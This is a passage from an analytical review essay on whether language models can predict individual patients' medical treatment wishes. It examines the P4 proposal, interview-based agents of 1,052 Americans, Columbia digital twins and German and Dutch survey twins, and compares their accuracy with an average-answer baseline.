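odds after the evidence = odds before × (how common the evidence is among those who want the treatment ÷ how common it is among those who don't)

Before considering the evidence, the odds that a person wants the treatment are 7 to 3. Evidence that is half as common among people who want the treatment as among those who don't changes the odds to 7 to 6, and evidence that is a quarter as common changes them to 7 to 12. The prediction changes only if the evidence is less than 3/7 (about 0.43) as common in the first group as in the second. The stronger evidence therefore raises accuracy across the 1,000 people from 70% to 75%, while the weaker evidence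 leaves it at 70%.

When most people agree, a model needs much stronger evidence to predict that someone disagrees. About 95% of the older Swiss respondents said they would forgo life-prolonging measures if recovery was unlikely. To predict that someone belongs to the other 5%, a model would need evidence nearly 20 times as common in that group as in the majority.

Weak evidence can add up. Two facts that are each half as common among people who want the treatment as among those who don't count together as much as one fact that is a quarter as common, and they reverse the prediction. This holds only if, among people with the same wish, one fact doesn't make the other more likely, so fifty posts repeating one opinion are much closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

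A predictor therefore needs to know how common the wish is and how common the evidence is in each group. The patient's emails contain neither figure, so the model has to get them from text about other people. This undercuts one of the advantages that Earp and colleagues claim for a P4, that with enough personal data it would not require the patient to resemble people with a similar background. The claim holds if the patient has stated the wish. Otherwise, any inference from the emails to a wish about the feeding tube depends on how such statements and wishes are correlated in other people.

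The starting figure may also be wrong, because a model learns how often people write something, and the people who write about intensive care are not typical. Suppose the training text leads the model to start from 40% instead of 70%. The weaker evidence would then lower its estimate to 25%, so it would predict "no" with 75% confidence when the correct estimate is a 54% chance of "yes".

The fifth version of the P4 handles these problems best, because its starting model has already learned from surveys of treatment wishes. It would also be the most similar of the five to a PPP, but it would use richer information about each patient.

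### Common views in a familiar voice

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, worry that a fine-tuned model may fall back on the most frequent view in its original training text, while using the words and phrases of a patient who wanted the opposite. Sometimes the common answer is also the best prediction, as in the 54% case above. But the most frequent view in the text may not be the most frequent view among patients, and a familiar voice hides how little the answer has to do with the patient. The arithmetic of the emails makes their scenario quite plausible, because style is easier to learn than preferences.

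Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem developers can address. Whether the personal text or the original training dominates depends partly on how much of the network developers update and how many passes they run. They say the balance will remain speculative until someone tests a P4, and they quote another commentator's advice, "let's build them and find out". Their reply is reasonable but incomplete, because more passes over an archive make a model follow it more closely but cannot supply a wish that the archive doesn't contain.

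Their reply also cites two new results as encouraging, but neither supports a P4 very well. The first, the Swiss resuscitation predictor, is not a language model. The second is the normalised accuracy of about 85% for agents built from interviews, which they compare with relatives' raw accuracy on a different kind of question.

Sharadin also worries about how to get a prediction out of the model. Politeness, punctuation and choice of words can change a model's answers, and in one study models gave less accurate information when the question suggested that the user was uneducated. Wordings that work for one model may fail for another, and fine-tuning can change which ones work. Developers could also build each of the five versions of the P4 in several ways, and the versions may give different predictions for the same patient. Sharadin asks what principle a doctor could use to choose between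 them.

The wording of the question matters most when the estimate is close to 50%. If rewording moves an estimate by ten points, a patient at 95% still gets the same prediction, but a patient at 54% may get the opposite one. Earp and colleagues suggest combining the answers to many wordings, which should reduce arbitrary variation but won't remove an error that all the wordings share.

To choose among versions, they propose testing each one on hypothetical scenarios, as researchers already do with relatives. Where possible, researchers would also study people shortly before they lose the capacity to decide, and again if they recover it. These tests would show which versions are better on average, which answers a good part of Sharadin's question. They would not settle every case, since two versions that are each right for 75% of patients could still disagree on up to half of them.

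One concession in the reply makes testing harder. The philosopher Ben Schwan had asked whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits the patient's values. Earp and colleagues choose the second. They say that if a patient refused drips only because of a morbid fear of needles, a P4 should not predict refusal. This may well be ethically right, but the tests they propose compare predictions with stated choices, and a developer whose P4 gets a choice wrong could say that the prediction reflected the patient's deeper values. To prevent this, researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as the right answer, for example by letting patients reconsider after discussing their reasons.

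### Marchegiani's dilemma

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a P4 would have no good use even if the experiments go well. A P4 is meant to be accurate and to base its answer on the patient's own values instead of on statistics about other people. It can do both only if the patient's records contain relevant evidence, and in that case doctors and relatives would do better to read the evidence themselves. If the records contain none, the model will still produce an answer from patterns in its general training, and readers may mistake that answer for the patient's own view.

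Marchegiani illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and will be completely paralysed if she survives. In one version of the story, Alice told a close friend in a message a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and on a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. Her family would learn more from the message itself, because they could see that it was recent, serious and part of a long conversation. Fine-tuning on bare text discards those details.

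In another version, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that condemns withdrawing life support, and she often repeated its teaching. Lately she has told a friend that she has doubts, but she still repeats the teaching to her family to avoid their judgment. A model that learns from frequency would probably predict that she wants to stay on life support because, as with the fifty posts, it would treat each repetition as independent evidence. Extra training passes over the more important sources would not help, since she expressed her doubts and repeated the teaching in private conversations during the same period.

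Marchegiani's alternative is a Patient Preference Retriever, a search tool that finds relevant statements in the records and shows them word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. Families could check what it found, but it might also show them messages that the patient never meant them to see.

The objections to fine-tuning are strong, but Marchegiani's dilemma is too simple. It assumes that the records either indicate the preference or don't, whereas evidence comes in degrees. Many things are less informative than Alice's message to her friend but more informative than a history of takeaway orders, such as how she spoke about her grandfather's stroke or how she handled an earlier illness. Each shifts the odds a little, and two together might reverse a prediction that neither would reverse alone. A retriever would list this evidence but leave relatives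 to weigh it, and relatives tend to be guided by what they would want themselves.

A model that had learned the right ratios could help with the weighing, but it would be using statistics about other people, which Marchegiani would count as a return to the PPP. That objection is to what the prediction is based on, so the prediction could still be accurate.

A language model also doesn't have to be fine-tuned to be useful here. It could read the retrieved statements, with their dates and settings, in its prompt. Researchers could test whether the model's estimate helps by giving some relatives only the retrieved statements and others the statements plus the estimate, then comparing which group came closer to what patients say they want. If the estimate added nothing, Marchegiani would be right in practice, even if the theoretical evidence is messy.

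### When a predictor is rewarded for changing preferences

Sharadin's moral objection would apply even to an accurate P4. Some preferences are easier to predict than others, so developers who reward a system only for accuracy reward it as much for making people's preferences predictable as for learning what they are. Sharadin compares the P4 to the programs that recommend videos on TikTok or YouTube, and cites evidence that users who watch mild content move on to more extreme content after recommendations.

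The argument works only if the predictions influence what people want, developers measure accuracy after that influence, and they use the measurements to train the system further or choose which version to keep. Video recommenders can meet all three conditions because users react to each recommendation and the company trains the next version on those reactions.

The basic P4 meets none of them. It learns from emails the patient has already written, which its predictions cannot change. The patient is unconscious when the doctor asks the question, and usually never gives an answer that could be used to score the prediction. The output might sway the relatives, which is a serious matter, but nothing in its training rewards swaying them.

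The conditions could hold if people used a P4 while they were still well. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that it could fill in a draft advance directive for the person to approve or edit. Suppose that 70% of people want a treatment and the P4 drafts a "yes" for everyone. If a third of the others leave the draft unchanged, because they are unsure or would rather not think about it, 80% of people will sign a "yes". A developer who scored the drafts against the signed directives would measure 80% accuracy, ten points above the share of people who wanted the treatment, even though the P4 used no information about individuals. If the developer then kept whichever version people corrected least, this would favour drafts that are hard to refuse. Asking people for their wishes before they see the draft, and scoring it against those first answers, would remove that advantage.

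## Agents built from interviews with 1,052 Americans

Defenders of the P4 cite the 85% figure from an experiment by Park and colleagues as evidence that language models can predict individuals. The team built an agent for each of 1,052 Americans by instructing a language model to answer as that person. The 2024 paper used OpenAI's GPT-4o. A revision of November 2026, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, repeats the tests with Claude Opus 5.5 and adds comparisons, including one with the average-answer baseline.

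### From a conversation to an agent

A survey firm recruited adults from an online panel in 2024, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which read its questions aloud and transcribed the answers. The team used a slightly shortened script from the American Voices Project, an interview study by other researchers, so that the team could not tailor the questions to its own tests. The script starts with the participant's life story, then covers family, work, health, money, religion, race and politics. The interviewer also asked each participant roughly 82 follow-up questions, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

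The researchers build each agent by prompting a model, without training it. They give it the full interview transcript and up to four survey questions with their answer options, and tell it to answer exactly as this person would. They send the transcript again with each new set of questions. The 2024 agents also used notes on the transcript that GPT-4o wrote from the viewpoint of several social sciences, and reasoned through every answer option before choosing. The researchers dropped both aids for the newer model because they made no difference.

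After the interview, participants answered 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion, and filled in a personality questionnaire. They also played five games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers built other agents for comparison. Some were given only a participant's age, gender, race, political ideology and party. Others were given a paragraph in which the participant described themselves as they might to a stranger. A third group was given the participant's answers to the personality questionnaire and the rest of the survey, except the answers the agents had to predict. A fourth was given these answers and the interview.

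### What the 85% leaves out

The 2024 interview agents' normalised accuracy of 85% is their raw accuracy (69%) divided by the participants' retest accuracy (81%). The team later removed 27 questions that also appeared in the interview, which lowered the normalised accuracy to 83%. The table gives raw accuracy on the remaining 150 questions.

| Information used | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
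| None: the most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Short self-description | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 79.5% |

In the original paper, the interview agents scored more than nine points higher than the demographic and self-description agents. But both of those did worse than giving everybody the most common answer to each question. The 2024 interview agents beat that baseline by only about six points. The baseline's normalised accuracy is about 75%, so most of the 83% requires no knowledge of the person.

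The GPT-4o interview agents closed about 31% of the gap between the baseline and retest accuracy. The Claude agents closed half of it with the interview alone and two thirds with the interview and survey answers together. The agents therefore captured substantial information about individuals, though much less than one might infer from the "85%" figure.

The retest figure may be slightly too high a standard for the agents. Participants' answers agreed more closely over two weeks than earlier estimates of these questions' reliability would suggest. Some people probably remembered their first answers, which would raise their consistency without making their answers any more predictable.

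Another test in the revision shows more directly that the agents use the interviews. The researchers ran the model 200 times with no information about any person, and on average 98% of the runs gave the same answer to a given question. When an interview agent's answer differed from this generic one, it matched the participant's answer 62% of the time, while the generic answer was right in at most a quarter of those cases. Adding random variation to the generic answer could not produce this result.

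Demographics and self-descriptions add almost nothing by comparison. One participant wrote about being 20, living in New York, and liking sports, travel and time with family, which is little help in predicting their views on gun permits or their confidence in banks.

With enough data, a conventional statistical model can do as well as the best Claude agents. Park and colleagues trained one on about 840 other people's answers to each question, along with everyone's demographics and their answers to the other survey and personality questions, and it reached 72.6%. With 200 people's answers per question, it reached 69.8%, about the same as the interview agents. Unlike the statistical model, the agents don't need other people's answers to a question, so they can also make predictions for a survey that no one has run.

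In *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lead researcher Joon Sung Park likens an agent to a good friend or a therapist predicting someone's answers. The experiment didn't test friends or therapists, but the comparison seems worth testing. Relatives have a poor record of predicting patients' preferences in medicine, so friends might not be very hard to beat.

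### Facts are easier than opinions

The 150 questions cover both opinions and facts about people's lives. The interview improves Claude's predictions of the facts far more than its predictions of the opinions.

| Kind of question | Number | Demographics | Interview | Other survey answers | Participants' retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and voting | 67 | 62% | 67% | 69% | 78% |
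| Social and moral attitudes | 30 | 61% | 65% | 68% | 79% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health or social class | 18 | 45% | 66% | 62% | 76% |
| Facts and behaviour | 35 | 65% | 80% | 76% | 85% |

The interview agents lead the demographic agents by four or five points on the attitudes in the first two rows, compared with 15 points on facts and behaviour. These two rows contain almost two thirds of the questions but account for only about a third of the interview agents' overall lead. The smaller leads are more relevant to predicting preferences.

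Survey answers are better for predicting attitudes, probably because they resemble the answers the agent has to predict. For instance, an agent predicting someone's view of sex before marriage could use the same person's view of sex between young teenagers.

### How much the interview gives away

An interview agent may predict an answer correctly simply because the participant already gave it in the interview. The team has not released the transcripts, which are hard to anonymise. It has published its code and the interview script, and academics can apply for the survey responses and the agents' predictions. Outsiders can therefore compare the interview questions with the test questions, but they can't check what else participants said.

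In response, Park and colleagues screened all 54,694 pairings of an interview question with a survey question, first with a language model and then by human review, and found the 27 duplicates. For example, both the interview and the survey asked whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while they were growing up. Putting the duplicates back would raise the Claude interview agents' accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%.

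Removing duplicate questions doesn't remove answers that people volunteer. One participant said, "I've been on disability for about 17 years", so they almost certainly don't have a supervisor at work. To see how often this happens, the team had Claude read 200 transcripts and look for the answer to each survey question. Claude judged that the transcript stated the answer to 10.5% of a person's questions, and stated or implied the answer to 41.4%. For political attitudes and votes, the figures were 2% and 26%. On questions whose answers were neither stated nor implied, the interview agents were still about five points more accurate than the demographic agents.

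It is fair for a model to use an answer the person stated in the interview, as a friend would. But a doctor mostly needs a prediction when the patient never stated a wish, and for that case the five-point lead is more relevant than the overall score. The lead is also less certain, because Claude both made the predictions and judged what the transcripts implied. If Claude used a hint without recognising it, the question would go in the "neither" group and inflate the lead there. Checking this would take independent readers with access to the transcripts. An outside check would be especially welcome because three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding it, but revised the paper afterwards.

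### A shorter interview works nearly as well

When the team deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the accuracy of the Claude interview agents fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. With a fifth of the interview, the agents kept over three quarters of their lead over guessing the most common answer. When a bullet-point summary replaced the transcript, accuracy was 68.7%, so the agents relied on what people said and hardly at all on how they said it.

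Park and colleagues suggest that once the model has relevant information on a topic, further details rarely change its prediction. Political opinions also tend to be correlated, so a single remark can help the model predict many answers. For example, one participant's statement about being "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations" gave the model a basis for predicting their view of the death penalty.

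The interview agents' answers follow ideology more closely than people's own answers do. Across 92 political and social questions, participants' answers had an average correlation of 0.26 with their own ideology, ignoring the direction of the relationship. The agents' answers had an average correlation of 0.43 with the ideology they attributed to the participant. As a result, the agents make liberals look more uniformly liberal, and conservatives more uniformly conservative, than they are. Even after a two-hour interview, an agent for someone with an unusual mixture of views is likely to be too typical of that person's side.

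### Personality and money

The personality questionnaire gives each person a score from 1 to 5 on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The original paper correlated each participant's five scores with the agent's five predictions, then averaged the correlations over participants. It did the same with each person's five choices in the games. These correlations are across questions, so an agent can raise them by predicting patterns common to most people, such as higher scores on some traits than others or parting with more money in some games. The revision also gives correlations across people, shown here for the Claude interview agents.

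| | Across questions: agents | Across questions: retest | Across people: agents | Across people: retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Economic games | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

For personality, 0.56 is a respectable result, because the agents distinguish extroverts from introverts to some degree. But the 2024 agents' predictions missed participants' trait scores by 0.67 points on average, slightly more than the 0.65 points from predicting the sample's average scores for everyone. Readers could not have inferred this from the normalised correlation of 0.80 in the original paper. The Claude agents missed by 0.57 points when given the interview, and by 0.47 when also given the survey answers.

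The five experiments provide less evidence about individuals because they compare groups. In one, participants read about a nursing-home employee who switched patients' medications either deliberately or by accident, and those who read the deliberate version were more inclined to assign blame. Across the five experiments, the interview agents predicted well which effects would be larger, with a correlation of 0.91, but the effects they predicted were typically about five times too large. With only five experiments, that correlation is very uncertain.

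The games are the only part of the study in which participants' choices could cost them money. In the dictator game, a player divides $5 with another participant. In the public goods game, four players each decide how much of $4 to put into a common pot, which the researchers double and split equally. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Claude interview agents' predictions were off by 0.28 on average, the same as predicting the average choice for everyone. Adding the survey answers didn't help. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two rounds.

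The team's Stanford HAI policy brief, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, cautions that current designs "must cover some distance before their use is reliable". Park and colleagues suspect that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. That may be right, but the interviews also contained very little about this kind of choice. Claude found a basis for inferring how someone would play in only 5.5% of cases, so missing information may explain the failure as much as any gap between what people say and what they do.

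## The Columbia tests of digital twins

Park and colleagues have kept their interview transcripts private, so other researchers cannot rebuild the interview agents. A group at Columbia University instead published a dataset from which anyone can build digital twins of about 2,000 Americans. The group later invited the same people back for 19 new studies.

### The dataset and its first result

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, describe how they built the Twin-2K-500 dataset. They recruited Americans online in early 2025, sampling by age, sex and ethnicity to represent the population. Over about five weeks, 2,058 people completed four waves of questions, which took them nearly two and a half hours on average. The first three waves contained 500 questions. Of these, 279 came from personality tests, 85 measured cognitive ability, 34 measured economic preferences such as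 willingness to take risks, and 14 asked about demographics. Another 48 came from classic experiments on biases in judgement, and 40 asked whether the participant would buy a product at a given price.

To test the twins, the team held back each person's answers to the 88 questions on biases and products, gave a language model the person's other answers, and had it predict the missing ones. The twins were 71.7% accurate. The participants' retest accuracy in the fourth wave was 81.7%, so the twins' normalised accuracy was about 88%.

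That is lower than the 92.6% that Ahn and colleagues found for the average-answer baseline on this dataset.

The twins also reproduced about half of the known experimental effects, but a model can do that without knowing anything about the participants. Wang and colleagues reanalysed 12 of the experiments to separate this ability from predicting individuals' answers. In one experiment, people are more willing to gamble when the options are described as losses than when the same options are described as gains. This difference was 0.76 standard deviations among the participants and 0.94 among their twins, which is a fairly good match. But among people who had read the same version, the correlation between participants' answers and those of their twins was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

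The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong. Whether a model correctly predicts an experiment's average effect on a group is therefore poor evidence of whether it can tell the group's members apart.

### Nineteen new studies

Toubia and colleagues used well-known experiments that may have been described in the model's training data, and did not compare the twins with a model given only people's demographics. Peng and colleagues, a larger team that includes most of the same researchers, addressed both problems. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of the original participants took part in further studies on subjects such as online privacy, hiring by algorithm, luxury goods and misinformation. Some of these studies reused published designs, but many were new. The team publicly registered 164 outcomes in advance, so it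 could not select outcomes afterward to suit a conclusion.

Each twin was GPT-4.1 with all of one person's earlier answers in its prompt. It answered the same versions of the questions as that person. The table compares these twins with models that had less information.

| Information about the person | Range-scaled accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona (over 500 questions) | 0.748 | 0.197 |
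| Demographics only (14 questions) | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None: random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers about personality, reasoning and money were only 0.002 more accurate than twins given only demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model given no information about the person scored within 0.014 of the full twin. Always predicting the participants' average answer would probably be a harder baseline to beat, because a model without data has to guess what people usually say. Even the full twins' average answer to a question differed from the participants' average by about 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only about ten people.

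The correlations are more encouraging, since the full persona clearly does better than demographics. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues note that height and intelligence are correlated about as strongly.

A model with no information about anyone reached 0.080 because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers changed with the version. Some of the full twins' 0.197 presumably also comes from these differences between versions rather than from information about the participants.

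### How the correlation can rise while accuracy barely moves

Peng and colleagues point out that more data can help a model rank people correctly even if its predictions are all still one point off, as in the example of Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan.

A constant error of this kind isn't needed to produce the pattern, because weak information never improves accuracy much. If a model makes the best possible use of information that has a correlation of r with people's answers, and the errors are roughly bell-shaped, then:

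average error with the information ≈ average error without it × √(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.2 therefore reduces the average error by only 2%, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 13%. Raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 should reduce the error by about 0.9%. The demographic twins had an average error of 0.254, and 0.9% less is 0.252, which gives an accuracy of 0.748, the same as the full twins had. The calculation is rough, since it treats 164 different outcomes as one, but it suggests that the flat accuracy is an expected result of the small gain in correlation rather than a separate failure.

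Range-scaled accuracy can also make a real improvement look trivial. On one outcome, how much people felt a lack of control, the full persona raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. That rise in accuracy is equivalent to a 14% drop in average error, from 0.108 to 0.093.

The right measure depends on how the predictions will be used. A company that wants to send an offer to the tenth of its customers most likely to accept it only needs a model that ranks customers correctly. A doctor with one unconscious patient needs to know whether that patient would want a treatment. A model that ranks patients correctly by how likely they are to want it could still be wrong about many of them if it sets the cutoff between yes and no in the wrong place.

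### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the twins' errors. They had not registered these analyses in advance, so the results are more tentative than those in the table. They describe five distortions.

Insufficient individuation means that the twins are too similar to one another. The twins' answers varied less than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answer was closer to the answer of a model with no persona (17.5% of the scale away) than to the real person's answer (25.2% away).

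This narrow spread is a serious fault in a simulated population, but less clearly a fault in a prediction, because the most accurate predictions stay close to the average when evidence is weak. With a correlation of 0.2, they would vary only a fifth as much as people's real answers. Peng and colleagues propose the human spread as a benchmark for future twins, but a developer could match it by adding random noise, which would make the predictions worse.

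Stereotyping means relying too much on demographics. The full twins' answers were closer to those of the demographic twins (13.2% of the scale away) than to those of the model with no persona or the real participants. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, a news release on the study's 2026 publication in *Science Advances*, describes this as answering like an average woman instead of an individual one. Some of this closeness is unavoidable because the full persona includes the same 14 demographic facts.

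The twins were also more accurate for participants with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues call this representation bias. The usual explanation is that such people are better represented in the training text. For the moderates, a simpler explanation may be that people who tend to choose the middle of a scale can never be very far from a cautious prediction.

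Ideological bias appears when the twins' answers lean in a consistent direction. For example, the twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the participants were, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. The difference is starker in the original dataset, where about 45% of participants supported more deportations of people staying in the United States illegally, compared with 26% of their twins. More data may not correct this bias, since DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind the project, reports that richer persona descriptions lead to more progressive answers.

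Hyper-rationality means that the twins' answers show more knowledge and better reasoning than those of the people they imitate. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, compared with about 10% of the participants. In the new studies, the twins again answered knowledge questions almost perfectly, while the participants did not.

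Sometimes the model's training text has the opposite effect and makes the twins look more human. Peng and colleagues tested whether people tend to stay with whichever option is preselected. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. The model had probably learned the published result, which is a good reason to distrust tests that rely on famous experiments.

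Such distortions could matter for patients. One question in the original dataset asked participants to imagine a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but has a 5% chance of killing them. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. Even if every twin that refused matched a person who refused, the twins were wrong for about nine in ten of the people who refused. Toubia and colleagues suspect that the twins' answers reflect more trust in medicine than people have.

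### What the survey answers could reveal

The twins' answers correlated more strongly with those of their human counterparts on questions about cognitive skills, interactions with technology, and some social topics, such as conflict, helping others and personality. The correlations were weaker for politics and for questions where one answer would make a person look good. On the latter, the twins seemed more likely than the participants to give that answer.

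The results might be generally weak because the model makes poor use of the persona, or because the persona contains little that bears on the new questions. Peng and colleagues investigated this with XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. For each outcome, they trained it on the personas and real answers of some participants, then used it to predict the other participants' answers from their personas.

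Even when trained on 650 people's answers to the same question, XGBoost reached a correlation across people below 0.29. The twins were given nobody's answers to the new questions, but their correlation matched that of XGBoost trained on about 180 people. Their accuracy matched that of XGBoost trained on only about 75.

So the language model extracts a fair share of the useful information in the data, but there isn't much to extract. Someone's scores on 19 personality tests and a set of logic puzzles reveal little about whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. XGBoost might have improved further with thousands of participants, so 0.29 isn't a firm limit. People's inconsistency must also account for some of the shortfall.

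Changes to the twins themselves made little difference. Other base models and a fine-tuned version did no better overall than GPT-4.1 at its least random setting, which reached a correlation of 0.232. A summary about a tenth as long as the full persona worked about as well.

### Twins built from German and Dutch surveys

Digital twins did much better in a German test. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large survey that has followed households since 1984. They randomly set aside 183 questions for testing and put up to 766 others in the persona. Their best twins reached a correlation across people of 0.59, three times the Columbia figure.

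A more powerful model can't explain the difference, because the survey's licence limited the German researchers to models they could run on their own hardware, and they chose three that fit on a single graphics processor. Predicting what most people say can't explain it either, because that earns no credit on this measure. In one set-up of the German study, the model's accuracy rose from about 65% with no persona to 76% with the full persona, a gain of 10.8 percentage points. The equivalent gain at Columbia was 1.4 points. The German study didn't use average answers as a baseline, and the gain over that baseline would probably be somewhat smaller than 10.8 points.

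Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German data contain more information about individuals than the Columbia personality tests do. That probably explains part of the difference in results, but the test questions also differ. Only seven of the 183 German test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, while 41 concerned migration and integration and 27 concerned employment. Because the researchers split the questions at random, the persona usually included answers to many other questions on the same subject. A model given a persona that shows someone was born in Germany and is retired can answer many questions about migration and work. Facts were also easier than opinions for the interview agents to predict.

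Another of their results fits this explanation. They expected the most useful persona questions to be the ones people answer most differently, but randomly chosen questions worked just as well. Using more questions did help. Each added question makes it more likely that the persona includes a question similar to the one the model has to answer.

In the Dutch test, the information in the personas was further removed from the test questions. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a panel that repeats some questionnaires regularly and runs others only once. For their main results, they built personas from 500 people's background data and answers to one-off surveys before 2023, then predicted the same people's answers to the regular questionnaires in 2023. The table shows how GPT-5.4 did as it received more information.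 The last column measures how far the predicted distribution of answers to a question was from the real one, with 0 meaning identical.

| Information about the person | Exact matches | Distance from the real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a summary of past answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus the past answers closest in meaning to the question | 53.1% | 0.306 |

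Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 53.6%. Personal data therefore made the models much better at describing the group but only slightly better at predicting individuals. Some of the improvement for the group is presumably because a model with 500 different personas gives more varied answers than a model with none. Jia and colleagues also clustered the respondents by their answers, and the clusters based on the models' predictions bore almost no relation to those based on the real answers.

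The models were most accurate on questions that most people answer alike and for respondents whose answers were typical, and least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers. When Jia and colleagues trained a separate program to predict which answers the model would get right, the most useful predictor was how much people's answers to the question varied. So the models did best where the average-answer baseline also does best and knowing the individual matters least.

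The Dutch results seem to contradict the Columbia ones on two points because the studies measured different things. On politics, Jia and colleagues found a close match between distributions of answers, while the Columbia twins did badly at predicting individuals. Jia and colleagues also found that accuracy hardly varied with gender, age or type of household, but their comparison did not cover education, income, politics or religion, where the Columbia tests found differences.

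### The case for better construction

People who build twins have replied that the early results should improve with better methods. Toubia and colleagues called their own first figures a lower bound. Kinzinger and Hartmann conclude that a company could build useful twins from the customer data it already has, if there is enough of it and the company makes a few good technical choices.

They have some evidence for this. Giving the models a person's original questions and answers instead of a written summary raised average accuracy by 6 or 7 percentage points for two of the three models, and by less than 1 point for the third. The summaries lost detail. For example, one person answered "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, when asked about getting annoyed when others take their attention away, but the summary said only that she does not get annoyed. The Columbia summary, which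 worked as well as the full record, kept numerical scores and showed how each person compared with others.

Letting the models reason before answering raised the correlation across people by 0.07 for one model and 0.04 for another, but not for the third. It left accuracy about the same and made the models 3 to 21 times slower.

These gains are worthwhile but small compared with the gap between 0.20 and 0.59. Jia and colleagues doubt that better retrieval or a different model would solve the main problem, which they think is how varied people's answers are. How closely the persona relates to the question seems at least as important. Researchers could test this with the German data by removing from each persona every question on the same subject as the one the model has to answer, and measuring how far the correlation falls. If it fell most of the way to the Columbia level, a developer who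 wanted to predict treatment wishes would do better to ask people about a few similar medical situations than to collect hundreds more answers about their personalities.

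## Separating the person from the average answer

The low correlations between the Columbia twins and real people could mean that people's answers are largely random, in which case no predictor could do much better, or that people have stable opinions that the twins miss. A single set of answers can't distinguish these explanations, but the Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice. Ahn and colleagues used these repeated answers, along with three other public datasets, to estimate how much of the difference between people is stable and how much of that stable part a language model captures.

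### The parts of an answer

Suppose that Cara rates how much she would want a second operation at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the question average is 50. Her personal deviation is 20, which the analysis divides into three parts:

70 = 50 (question average) + 4 (general tendency) + 10 (response to this question) + 6 (noise)

Noise is the part that would not recur if Cara answered again. Her general tendency is how far her stable answers fall above or below other people's, averaged across all the questions. She may want more of any treatment than other people do, or she may just like choosing high numbers. The remaining 10 points are her stable response to this particular question. Someone who likes jazz more than most people do, and coriander less, has two such responses in opposite directions.

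A single answer doesn't reveal these parts, but asking many people the same questions twice shows how large each part usually is. If people who are above average on one question tend to be above average on the others both times, the general tendency is large. If they are above average on the same question both times but not on the others, the question-specific part is large. Differences between people that appear only one of the two times count as noise.

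Ahn and colleagues score predictions with the squared correlation between real and predicted deviations, which they call de-meaned R². Cara's real deviation is 20, and if a model predicts 55 for her, her predicted deviation is 5. The table adds invented answers for the other three patients.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 50 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Prediction | 55 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
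| Real deviation | 0 | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| Predicted deviation | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |

Multiplying each person's two deviations and adding up the results gives 200. The squared real deviations add up to 800 and the squared predicted ones to 100. Because both sets of deviations average zero here, the squared correlation is simply:

de-meaned R² = 200² ÷ (800 × 100) = 0.5

The predictions therefore account for half of the variation in people's deviations. But they are wrong by 10 points on average, exactly as much as predicting 50 for everyone, so on accuracy alone this model would look no better than the average-answer baseline.

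### The baseline wins in all four datasets

Researchers rarely make this comparison. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that support using language models in place of human participants. Of these, 35 checked only averages or other group-level results, and 11 also checked how answers were distributed. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none reported an average-answer baseline. One of those six papers was the original interview study by Park's team, which has since added the baseline.

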